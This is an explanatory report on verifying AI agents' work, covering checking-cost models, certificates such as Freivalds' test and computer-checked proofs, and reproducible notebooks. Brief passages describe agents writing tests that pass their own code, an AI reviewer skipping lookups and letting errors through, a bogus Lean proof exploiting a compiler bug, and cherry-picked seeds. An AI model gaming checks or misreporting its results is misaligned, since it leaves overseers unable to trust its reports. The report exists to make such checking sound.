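# Making AI agents' work cheap to check

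## Delegated work and what it costs to check

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a spreadsheet to carry out a task with many steps. Its deliverable is whatever it hands over at the end, such as a number, a report, a workbook or a dataset. People increasingly give agents analyses and research that they would once have done themselves or passed to a colleague, and they then have to decide whether to rely on the result. The checking cost of a deliverable is the time, skill and money needed to make that decision.

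Some of the effort of checking comes from the task itself, since a tax calculation is harder to check than a word count. Much of it, though, depends on the form in which the agent delivers the result. Suppose two agents arrive at the same correct total, but one types it into a message and the other delivers a working spreadsheet that shows every figure behind it. The reader can check the figures in the spreadsheet, but would have to redo the whole job to check the total in the message. Scripts that a reader can rerun also make checking easier, as do quotations that a text search can find in the source and datasets in which each row records where it came from.

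### One number, delivered two ways

Hamel Husain's *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (2026) describes a case from his work advising companies on AI products. A company builds a data agent, which answers business questions by finding the right tables in the company's databases and querying them. An employee asks for last quarter's net revenue from Product A, and the agent replies only that it was $4.21 million. That may well be right, but to check it, the employee would have to find the sales tables, decide what counts as net revenue, write the query and compare the results, which is the work she meant to delegate. Almost every company Husain has worked with builds an agent of this kind, and he calls giving only the answer a common mistake.

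His redesign starts from what he does as a data scientist when he needs to trust a number. He compares it with something a colleague has already vetted, such as a dashboard or an earlier analysis. He confirms its exact definition, such as whether net revenue includes returns and discounts, and checks it against a related quantity that should move with it, such as units sold. Then he breaks the total down by region or period, reads the query, and notes anything he could not confirm.

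In the redesigned version, the same $4.21 million comes with a short card of details and a notebook, a document that combines text, code and the code's results. The card lists the colleague's quarterly review from which the agent adapted its analysis, and the definition it used, gross sales minus returns minus discounts. According to the card, this matches the finance department's definition. The notebook contains the query, a few lines of SQL (the standard language for databases) that apply the definition to the order records and return 4,210,442. Another query splits the total by region: $1.74 million in the West, $1.16 million in the Central region, $0.89 million in the East and $0.42 million abroad. A reader can add the four figures in her head and see whether any region looks out of line with the previous quarter.

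At the end, the notebook lists what the agent could not confirm, which a reader could not learn from the answer alone. The returns table had no rows for the quarter yet, so the $0.7 million deducted for returns is an estimate. Also, 183 of the 12,480 customers appear in the billing system but not in the customer database, so $61,540 of revenue can't be attributed with certainty. That revenue is about 1.5% of the total, but the returns estimate equals about a sixth of it. If actual returns came in at $1 million, net revenue would be $3.91 million.

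In the sketch, the agent matches its *definition* against finance's but doesn't show a vetted figure for the same quarter beside the $4.21 million. Husain himself makes that comparison first, but the sketch leaves it to the user. An employee who has a vetted figure should still look at it, because a query can apply the right definition to an incomplete table. Husain reworks a lesson planner and a medical-report tool in similar ways, though a fifty-page medical opinion is much harder to make checkable than a sum.

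### Correct work and wanted work

Anyone checking the $4.21 million has to ask whether the agent did the work correctly and whether it did the work the user wanted. An agent can add up gross sales correctly when the finance department deducts returns and discounts. Every line of the query would be correct, but the figure would be useless to the employee. Engineers call the first check verification (building the product right) and the second validation (building the right product). NASA tells its project teams to keep asking throughout a design whether they are building the right product for its users, since a team can still change direction cheaply in the early phases.

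*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents. It uses "task alignment" for the match between what the user meant and what the agent understood, and reserves "verification" for the user's ability to judge the output. The two are easy to confuse in software testing. When an agent writes both a program and its tests, a passing test is no longer independent evidence, and the user has to read the tests to see whether they match what she meant.

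Agents' work often fails because the agent misunderstood the request. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations blindly compare deliverables from AI models with those from human experts. Stronger models have since replaced the 2025 models they tested, but the reasons for rejection are still instructive. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find the data and what layout the client expected, because it struggled to work out the missing context. A plain statement of the definition the agent used, placed next to the answer, exposes this kind of failure much better than a script or formula in the deliverable does.

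### Finding, understanding and judging

Checking divides roughly into finding the evidence, understanding it and judging it. To check the net revenue figure, a reviewer locates the right table and query, then reads the query and learns that the returns are an estimate. The reviewer then decides whether that estimate is good enough for its purpose, which may be answering a casual question in a meeting or filing with a regulator.

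Formats do not reduce all three equally. A link to the exact page of a source nearly eliminates the work of finding the evidence, but the reader must still decide whether the page supports the claim. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) breaks down the work of checking a scientific paper. A reviewer has to pick out the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, decide whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. Much of this work is reconstructing the structure of the argument, which the author had in mind but did not make explicit in the prose.

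Ma adds that an author has to lay out the structure only once, but if the author doesn't, every later reader has to reconstruct it. If five managers need to rely on the revenue figure, a single notebook that saves each of them an hour saves five hours in total. Experiments are needed to measure how much time such evidence saves. In one user study, participants using *HANSEL* (2026), an interface that attaches interactive evidence to a web agent's answers, verified those answers significantly faster than participants using a baseline interface.

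Judging work is also difficult because it has no natural stopping point, as Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). People generally know when they have finished making something, but a checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Feigh adds that checking offers little reward, because an hour of it may show only that nothing was wrong. People therefore weigh the effort of a check against what they expect to gain from it.

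### A simple cost model

That weighing can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that the deliverable contains an error, and *L* the loss if someone accepts the error and acts on it. A check costs *c*. Its detection rate *d* is the share of real errors that it catches, and redoing the work after a catch costs *r*. Then the expected costs are:

- accepting unchecked: *pL*
- checking first: *c + pdr + p(1 − d)L*

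The checker bears the checking cost *c* every time. With probability *pd*, the work is wrong and the check catches it, which adds the redo cost. With probability *p*(1 − *d*), the work is wrong and the check misses it, which adds the full loss.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, an accepted error costs $2,000, redoing the work costs $300, and the check catches 60% of errors.

| Choice | *c* | *d* | Sum | Expected cost |
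|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | none | none | 0.1 × 2,000 | $200 |
| Expensive check | $150 | 0.6 | 150 + 18 + 80 | $248 |
| Cheap check | $40 | 0.6 | 40 + 18 + 80 | $138 |
| Cheap check that catches more | $40 | 0.9 | 40 + 27 + 20 | $87 |

When a check costs $150, it makes sense to skip it and take the risk. People who approve an agent's work without checking it may be lazy, but they may also have done this calculation, at least roughly. A cheaper check will change the result, unlike lectures on vigilance. In computer science, a certificate is extra output that lets a reader confirm a result without repeating the work that produced it. A good certificate is one way to reduce the cost of the check from $150 to $40.

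A check's detection rate matters as much as its price. Raising *d* from 0.6 to 0.9 saves $51 per answer if the check costs the same. In general, a check saves money when *c* is less than *pd*(*L* − *r*). The most anyone should spend on a check is therefore $102 at a detection rate of 0.6 and $153 at 0.9, where even the expensive check would save money, though only $3. Wrong results pass an uninformative check almost as often as right ones. If a $40 check catches nothing, the user's expected cost is $240, more than if she had not checked, and she probably feels safer.

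Few measurements of these quantities exist. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which cost $361 and $86 at median wages. GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times faster than the experts, but the speedup fell to 1.12 times once the researchers added the review and a full redo whenever the model's work was not rated better than the human's. The full redo is a harsh assumption, since many of the losing deliverables were usable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculates the speedup on the opposite assumption, that fixing failures takes no time, and it still cannot exceed about 3.6 times if someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each output. Both calculations also assume that the review is perfect, or *d* = 1 in this report's terms.

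A check can be worthwhile for the employer but not for the worker. Suppose an error costs the firm $2,000 but causes only $500 worth of trouble for the analyst who forwards the revenue figure. For the analyst, accepting the answer unchecked costs $50 and the cheap check costs $78, so the analyst skips the check. That choice costs the firm $62 per answer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, using a similar model. In their model, a perfectly rational worker can delegate too much and check too little from the institution's point of view. A small difference in a worker's skill at checking can change the worker's best choice from careful review to none. They also find that for some workers, a better AI system lowers the quality of what the institution receives because it makes skipping the check more attractive.

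All of this assumes that the user knows *p*, the agent's error rate, which a deliverable does not show. The $40 check, with a detection rate of 0.6, is worth skipping once fewer than about 3.9% of answers are wrong. By the statistical rule that Lijo applies, a user would have to audit about 75 answers in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below that level. Few people keep such a count. More often they go by impression, and a mistaken impression leads to overreliance, accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

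Lijo tested how a mistaken belief affects an AI model acting as a reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the errors got through because it made too few lookups.

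### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a check never rejects good work, but real checks sometimes do. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a study of verification for AI reasoning, counts wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection as separate errors. Accepting a wrong answer degrades the output and erodes trust, while rejecting a right one wastes time and computing. In the worked example, suppose the $40 check also rejects 10% of sound answers and each rejection leads to a needless $300 redo. That adds $27, for a total of $165. If the check rejected more than about 23% of sound answers, accepting everything unchecked would be cheaper again.

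Producing the checkable format also takes extra work. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six document tasks typical of regulated financial firms, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. In the plain setup, the model only did the task, and a reviewer had to check all of the output because there was no basis for skipping any of it. In another setup, the model also cited the source passage for each item and stated how confident it was. A reviewer who started with the least confident items could then stop after 49% of the output, and in 17 of 20 configurations the errors left in the rest stayed within 1%.

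Each response took slightly longer, 11.9 seconds instead of 9.7, and accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.8%. Ahuja's sample is too small to show whether the drop in accuracy is real. If it is, the format that made checking easier also raised the error rate by more than a third, from 3.8% to 5.2%. The benefit also varied by task. On summaries of real public filings, the tool's stated confidence separated right items from wrong ones hardly better than chance, so a reviewer who trusted it would have been skipping items almost at random.

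The formula makes two smaller simplifications that matter in practice. First, it assumes that someone fixes every error a check catches, but Feigh cites research in which people became less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required. Second, it uses a single average loss, which hides rare disasters. Experts who graded GPT-5's failures in *GDPval* marked roughly 3% of them as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the study's cost figures do not account for these catastrophic failures. Where *L* could be a patient's injury or a false statement to investors, an average is a poor guide to how much checking is enough.

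### Verification as the bottleneck

Several writers now argue that what people can get out of AI is limited more by checking work than by producing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), gives the fullest version of this argument by comparing two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's wage, the expert's experience, and how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, which is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for a venture investment. More computing power does little to change any of these. The range of tasks that agents can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check, and firms have a private reason to use the unchecked output anyway, since others bear part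 of the loss. This is the same problem as the $150 check, on the scale of an economy. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini describes the outcome to Seb Murray as technical debt that builds up behind the scenes until it comes due.

Ma reports that in October 2025 the computer-science section of a major preprint server stopped accepting survey articles that had not passed peer review, because AI had made them quick and easy to write. The effort of writing a plausible paper had served as a rough filter, which AI removed. Husain reaches the same conclusion from product design. People used to check work incidentally while making it, and that check disappears when an agent makes it instead.

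Agents may already be good enough that low-stakes work doesn't need checking, as the 3.9% threshold suggests. At higher stakes, improving the agent helps less than one would expect. Lijo shows why by treating checking as a search, in which an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to put right if it gets out. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an unfound error remains exceeds 5 in 590, or about 0.85%. A sensible checker stops at that point however good the agent was. With a better agent she gets there sooner, but about 0.85% of all deliverables still go out with an unfound error, until the agent's own error rate drops below that figure and checking is no longer worthwhile. Halving the time it takes to find an error, by contrast, halves the share of deliverables that go out wrong. The exact numbers depend on the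 search curve that Lijo assumes, and the escape rate varies somewhat with other curves.

The economists' argument also has a weakness. They give evidence that automation is advancing quickly, such as AI systems' rise from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, but they largely assume that verification advances slowly. Their model counts any check that becomes measurable, such as an automated software test, as automated work, so "verification" covers only what people must still do by hand. This remainder therefore stays scarce partly by definition, and its size is an open question. The form of the deliverable directly affects the answer, because it can help people learn sooner how far to trust a result. Husain's employee can learn from the notebook within a minute that the returns are an estimate. Given only the $4.21 million figure, she might not have found out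 until the returns loaded, after she had used the number.

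## When checking a result is cheaper than producing it

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate for the claim that 8,633 is not prime. Checking them takes almost no work and catches every error.

### What makes extra output a certificate

The exact definition used here follows McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues' *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), a survey of programs that supply certificates. Such a program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* together with a witness *w*, which is another word for the certificate. A checker, either a short program or a person following a procedure, looks at all three and accepts or rejects. The extra output is a certificate if two conditions hold:

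- A right answer can always come with a witness that the checker accepts.
- A wrong answer can never come with such a witness, or can do so only with a small, known probability.

McConnell and colleagues add that the check must be easy to do, and that the reader must easily see why an accepted witness proves the answer correct. A complete log of an agent's steps fails the last requirement. A reader can confirm that each step took place, but to conclude that the answer is right, she would also have to show that those were the right steps, which is as hard as proving the program correct.

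### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Multiplying two large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) is slow, but in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to test the product. Suppose an agent multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, and reports C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, not 51.

The reader picks a vector *x*, a short column of random zeros and ones. She multiplies B by *x*, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by *x*. If C really is the product of A and B, A(B*x*) equals C*x* for every *x*. With *x* = (0, 1), B*x* is (6, 8) and A(B*x*) is (22, 50), but C*x* is (22, 51), so C is wrong. With *x* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the error stays hidden, because this vector ignores the column that contains it. A 2 × 2 matrix allows only four such vectors:

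| *x* | B*x* | A(B*x*) | C*x* | Exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

A check with one random vector *x* misses a wrong product at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry *d* in some row and column. That row of D*x* is a sum, and switching the matching entry of *x* from 0 to 1 changes the sum by *d*, so whatever the other entries are, the sum is zero for at most one of the two values. Each further random vector at least halves the chance of a miss, so after 20 vectors it is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

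Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, 1,000 for each of the product's million entries. One round of the test takes three matrix-vector products of a million multiplications each, so twenty rounds take 60 million, 6% as many as the ordinary method. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) reports that, for matrices of size 2,048, a dedicated method took 0.65 seconds to compute the product and 0.01 seconds to check it. With a general-purpose protocol, the check took 2.89 seconds, longer than the dedicated method took to compute the product. Fast checks usually depend on some special property of the problem.

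Freivalds' test needs no output from the agent beyond the matrix product itself. It requires exact arithmetic or an allowance for rounding. The reader also has to choose the vectors after the agent delivers the product, because an agent that knew them in advance could produce a wrong matrix that passes.

The random choice matters because a fixed check can miss the same error every time. Casting out nines, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, checks a multiplication by adding up each number's digits until one digit remains. This amounts to comparing remainders after division by 9. For 12 × 34, the digits reduce to 3 and 7, whose product 21 reduces to 3, and the correct answer 408 also reduces to 3. But the wrong answer 480 passes too, because swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. The method therefore never catches one of the most common copying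 errors. McConnell and colleagues show that if the checker instead divides by a prime picked at random from a large enough range, any given wrong product fails with high probability.

### Certifying algorithms and program checkers

Suppose an agent has to fit sixty meetings into two time slots so that nobody is due at two meetings at once. Computer scientists would draw this as a graph, with a point for each meeting and a line between any two that share an attendee. The agent must then color each point with one of two colors, one for each time slot, so that every line joins different colors. If it succeeds, the reader needs no proof beyond the timetable itself, and can check it by looking for a line that joins two points of the same color.

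If the agent answers only that no timetable exists, the reader has nothing to check. A certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate with every answer, would also return an odd cycle. This might be a ring of five meetings (budget, hiring, safety, IT and training) in which each shares an attendee with the next and the last shares one with the first. Neighbors in the ring need different slots, so the two slots have to alternate. Budget, safety and training would then get the same slot, but training and budget share an attendee. The reader only has to confirm the five shared attendees. Most claims that something doesn't exist have no such short proof.

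The algorithm finds the ring with little extra work. It colors one point, gives its neighbors the other color, and continues outward, recording which point determined the color of each new one. If a line joins two points of the same color, the algorithm traces both back to where their paths meet. The two paths and the line form the ring, which is an odd cycle. The reader only needs to see that an odd cycle makes two slots impossible. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm found it, or that every impossible case contains one.

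McConnell and colleagues drew much of their experience from LEDA, a software library for problems on graphs and in geometry. A bug in its test for planarity (whether a graph can lie flat without crossing lines) convinced two of them that such libraries should supply certificates. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), the developers adopted the idea around 1995 and reimplemented all the algorithms. The planarity program has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. Another program, which finds the largest possible set of pairs in a graph, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. A short checker is much easier to get right, and a wrong answer gets through only if the checker fails too.

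Even a simple checker can test too little. A checker for a sorted list must confirm both that the items are in order and that they are the same items as in the original. If it tested only the order, an agent that dropped forty awkward rows and sorted the rest would pass. The reader should compare the output with her own copy of the input, which the agent cannot change.

Certificates can also be slow to produce or unavailable. Supplying one makes the planarity test two to ten times slower. McConnell and colleagues knew of no certificate for the problem of splitting a network in two by removing links with the least total weight, although fast algorithms solve it.

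*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) deals with ordinary programs that supply no witness. The checker can run the program again on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts with high probability. If the program is wrong on the input being checked, the checker rejects with high probability. If it is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject.

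One of their checkers tests whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. If the program answers that they differ, the checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names, and runs the program to see whether it matches the result to the first graph. If the graphs differ, a correct program always gives the expected answer. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue about which one the checker picked, so the program can do no better than chance. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of a miss to less than one in a million. The program does most of the extra computation, but few business questions can be disguised this well.

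### Computer-checked proofs

A formal proof is the most general certificate available. It spells out every step of an argument in a language a computer can check. Lean is one such language, and its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules.

Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, shows how much human effort a computer check can replace. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took a year to close. The published proof ran to 129 pages. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, but nobody has to read them to know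 that the theorem follows. This saves experts' time, though compiling the whole proof to check it takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

Someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what the mathematicians intended, because Lean cannot check this. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is one line, and it was the only Lean code that people wrote. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team used a comparison tool to confirm that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a separate reference file.

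Other theorems have statements that are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its human proof is 15,000 pages long, according to *Scientific American*'s *The Enormous Theorem* (1985). The statement includes 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern, each of which must be defined. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives the statement in Lean without a proof, and defines most of these groups by explicit lists of generators and relations. If one relation is wrong, a computer could check a proof of a different theorem, though one participant in a Lean community discussion (2024) expected such definitions to be easy to write.

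Van Doorn's file also contains an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, under which any proposition is true. He added it openly so that he could leave proofs out, but it shows why a reader must check the axioms too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. Lean's definition of a text operation gave an empty string, while the compiled code for the same operation gave a nonempty one. Someone could therefore prove that an empty string equals a nonempty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

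The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A one-line command that lists the axioms behind a proof would have exposed the trick, because the list had a fourth axiom besides Lean's three standard ones, which meant the proof also relied on the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a second kernel, written independently by other developers, also accepted it.

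A theorem's name can mislead even when its proof is sound. Anthropic's proof contains versions of several famous theorems that cover only the cases it needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results. The restrictions don't weaken the final theorem, but a mathematician who reuses one of these intermediate results has to read its statement first.

### Reconstructing the reasoning

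In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) argue that, unlike in these examples, checking research delegated to agents is harder than doing it. Reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, they write, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it, while the author learns that logic by writing the script. A reviewer who skips a level of reasoning can miss errors that build on one another. Feng and Liu therefore expect the effort to grow with the length of the work and the depth of inference in it, which would make the tasks most worth delegating the hardest to check.

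Feng and Liu offer an argument but no measurements. In *GDPval*, expert review took about a quarter as long as doing the work. That is evidence against the claim that checking work takes nearly as much effort as doing it, though nobody knows how many errors those reviews missed.

The argument also assumes that the reviewer has to follow how the agent reached the result. A certificate removes that need. Freivalds' test works the same way whether the agent used a textbook method, an obscure one or a guess. If a 200-line script only has to sort one customer list, the reviewer can compare the output with the original list without reading the script.

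The premise holds when the deliverable is the method itself. McConnell and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a program worked on one input, and the program may still fail on the next. Someone who plans to run the script every month needs either a fresh check each time or confidence in the code. The premise also holds when a flaw in the method doesn't show in the result. Feng and Liu mention data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training and inflates its score. A reviewer can't tell from a score of 94% whether this happened, so they have to examine how the agent built the experiment.

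### Specifying the task

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a different objection, which applies even when checking takes no effort. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions and divides the human effort into specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Some decisions are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the user wants. In the model, each part of the effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Automated tests or formal proofs can reduce verification to a small, fixed amount of effort, but the user still has to settle every novel decision, because a test can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

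Someone has to decide whether to deduct returns from the net revenue figure, and checking the arithmetic can't settle that. But Liang's formula predicts a larger benefit from automatic checking than the verbal argument suggests. If 30% of decisions are novel, effort per decision falls from 0.37 units to 0.08 as checking goes from fully manual to fully automatic, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. Most of the saving comes from assuming that an agent with an automatic check can resolve 80% of the novel part by correcting itself. That is plausible if the user has already written tests for what she wants, but writing those tests is also part of specifying the work.

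Liang says that the proportional growth is an assumption. It poorly fits the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, where one line specified 13 million lines of work and people otherwise contributed only occasional remarks on priorities. But mathematics is unusual because a short sentence can fully define success, and Claude was also following a known proof. A market report for a particular client may need a new decision in every section about what to include and whom to compare.

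### Partial certificates in ordinary work

A full certificate requires a definition of the right answer precise enough to test, and evidence the reader can examine independently of the agent. Some office tasks meet both conditions, such as matching payments to invoices, where the reader can check each match against the original records. A strategy memo meets neither, because no procedure can test whether its advice is good and the evidence may not exist for years.

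Most deliverables fall in between and allow partial certificates, which rule out some kinds of error but not others. The four regional figures in Husain's example must add up to $4.21 million, so a reader can catch an addition error. But if the orders table is missing a week of sales, all four figures are too low and still add up. A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in a report, but not that the report is accurate. Relations that must hold in correct work, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity, are partial certificates too.

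Repeating Freivalds' test multiplies the reader's protection because each new random vector gives an independent chance of catching the same error. Using several partial certificates doesn't necessarily do this. For example, adding up the regions and rerunning the query both rely on the same orders table, so neither will reveal a week missing from it. A comparison with cash received, from the bank's records, could expose the gap.

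## Analyses delivered as scripts and notebooks that can be rerun

An agent that analyzes data usually writes code to do it, so delivering the code with the answer takes little extra work. The reader can then run the code to see whether it produces the same number. This is only a partial check, because it misses some very common errors.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one such error with three analysts at a company that sells through an online marketplace. They want to know how many different products bought in November were later returned. Their table has one row per order, with the date, product code, number of units and order status. Two of the analysts do the work themselves, one in a spreadsheet and one in code, and both get two. The third, Alex, asks an AI assistant how many "items" bought in November were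 returned. The assistant adds up the units instead of counting the different products, and answers five. Alex reads its explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. He finds the mistake only after comparing answers with his colleagues and looking through the intermediate data in one colleague's notebook.

Alex could rerun the assistant's script a hundred times and get 5 every time. But the filtered table that the script builds along the way would have shown him the problem. With invented product codes and quantities, it might look like this:

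| Product code | Units | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A-17 | 3 | Returned to seller |
| B-04 | 2 | Returned to seller |

### Four properties that people confuse

An analysis is rerunnable if its code runs from start to finish on the original data, on a computer without the author's leftover files, settings and software. It is reproducible if rerunning it gives the reported results. It is correct if those results answer the user's question from the right data, and robust if other reasonable analytical choices would lead to much the same conclusion.

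Alex's script is rerunnable and reproducible, but its answer is wrong. Even the correct answer, 2, may not be robust. If A-17 and B-04 are the same shirt in two sizes, an analyst who counts designs would get 1. Some datasets allow many defensible analyses whose results differ far more than this.

A script can also produce the right answer by luck. Code that counted the rows of the filtered table would output 2, but its count would be wrong in any month when customers returned the same product in two separate orders.

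In practice, too, a notebook that reruns without errors may not reproduce its original result. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) describes a rerun of 12,106 notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, that compared each notebook's new score with its original one. Of the 1,907 notebooks that ran without errors, 636, or a third, did not reproduce their original scores. Another 1,900 raised an error but still matched their original scores, which can happen when the failing step only draws a chart. An error message during a rerun is therefore weak evidence that the reported result was wrong.

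### What a complete package holds

A reader who gets a different number from a rerun needs to know why. Each item in a complete package removes one possible explanation.

| Item | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, or a fixed snapshot of it | Whether the data changed after the agent used it | Whether it was the right data |
| Exact software versions | Whether a newer library changed the result | Whether the method suits the question |
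| Random seeds | Whether chance explains the difference | Whether another seed would change the conclusion |
| One command from input to every reported number | Whether this code produced the reported numbers | Whether the code does what the user wanted |
| Saved intermediate tables | Which step introduced an error | Whether a plausible-looking choice was the right one |

The snapshot matters most when the data comes from a live database. In Husain's example, the returns for the quarter had not loaded when the agent calculated net revenue of $4.21 million. A month later, the same query could give a different figure even though the agent had made no mistake. With a copy of the data from the original day, the reader can check whether the figure changed because of new data or because of an error in the code.

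An agent should also record the exact version of each package it uses, which is called "pinning" the package. A list of package names is not enough, because a newer version may have dropped a function or changed its default settings.

Many analyses use random numbers, for instance to split records into training and test sets. Setting a seed, the starting value for the random number generator, makes the computer draw the same sequence on every run, so the result is repeatable. But the choice of seed is arbitrary. If a model scores 84% with one seed and 79% with another, reporting only the 84% is misleading, and the agent should report the spread over several seeds. Seeds also don't help with code that depends on the current date or time, such as a filter for "the last 90 days", which selects different rows when rerun the next day.

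A single command that reruns the analysis saves the reader from working out which scripts to run and in what order. It should write every reported number to a file that the reader can compare with the report, because an agent can report a number from the wrong run.

Intermediate tables are the only item that helps much with correctness. An agent should save one after each step that drops, merges or groups rows, along with its row count. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows matched, so the software paired every row in one with every row in the other and returned 25 rows without an error. A reader who expects five rows would immediately notice that there are 25. In another case, a merge kept only the years that appeared in both tables and dropped one without warning.

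### Output from cells run out of order

Notebooks, unlike scripts, can show results that differ from what their code produces when run from top to bottom. In Jupyter, a popular notebook program, the author can run separate cells of code in any order, and the results of earlier runs stay in memory. Suppose the first cell loads gross sales of $5 million, the second deducts 10% for returns, and the third prints the total. Run from top to bottom, the notebook prints $4.5 million. If the author runs the second cell twice before the third, the notebook deducts 10% twice and prints $4.05 million.

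Output can also go stale. If the author corrects the deduction to 8% but doesn't rerun the cells, the page shows the new code above the old total. Deleting a cell also leaves any values it created in memory. De Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues (2026) call this problem hidden state in *Plainbook*, meaning that the result depends on things the reader cannot see on the page.

Pimentel and colleagues tried different cell orders in a follow-up to their study of 1.4 million notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. This raised the share of notebooks that reproduced from 4.90% to 15.04%, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025).

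Jupyter numbers cells in the order they were run, so a notebook numbered 1, 7, 4 down the page was run out of order. A notebook numbered 1, 2, 3 may still contain a cell that the author edited after running it. An agent can reliably fix both problems by clearing the memory and running every cell from the top just before it delivers the notebook.

### Reruns of published notebooks

Researchers have repeatedly tried to rerun notebooks published with scientific papers, and most fail. The largest biomedical study is Samuel and Mietchen (2024), *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*. They found 27,271 notebooks and tried to rerun the 15,817 Python notebooks that came with a standard list of required packages. The packages installed for 10,388 of these. Only 1,203 then ran without errors, and 879 of those gave results identical to the originals. The other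 324, or 27% of those that ran, gave different results.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues tested whether better software environments would help. For each of 116 collections of code, a program worked out which packages the notebooks needed and built a container, an isolated environment with its own software. This fixed the installation failures in 64 of 96 collections. But only 59 of the 443 notebooks ran without errors, and only 15 matched the original in every cell. Most of the remaining errors came from modules the code couldn't find (172 notebooks) or missing data files (93). The paper also reports a 71.5% success rate for code that came without a package list, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

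Two features of the test make the results look worse than they would for a newly delivered analysis. First, all the containers used Python 3.10, although some of the notebooks were written for Python 2.7. Second, the comparison required identical output, and 114 notebooks contained code whose output can change on every run, such as code that draws random numbers or reads the current time. A notebook that prints its running time would fail to match even if every finding were the same.

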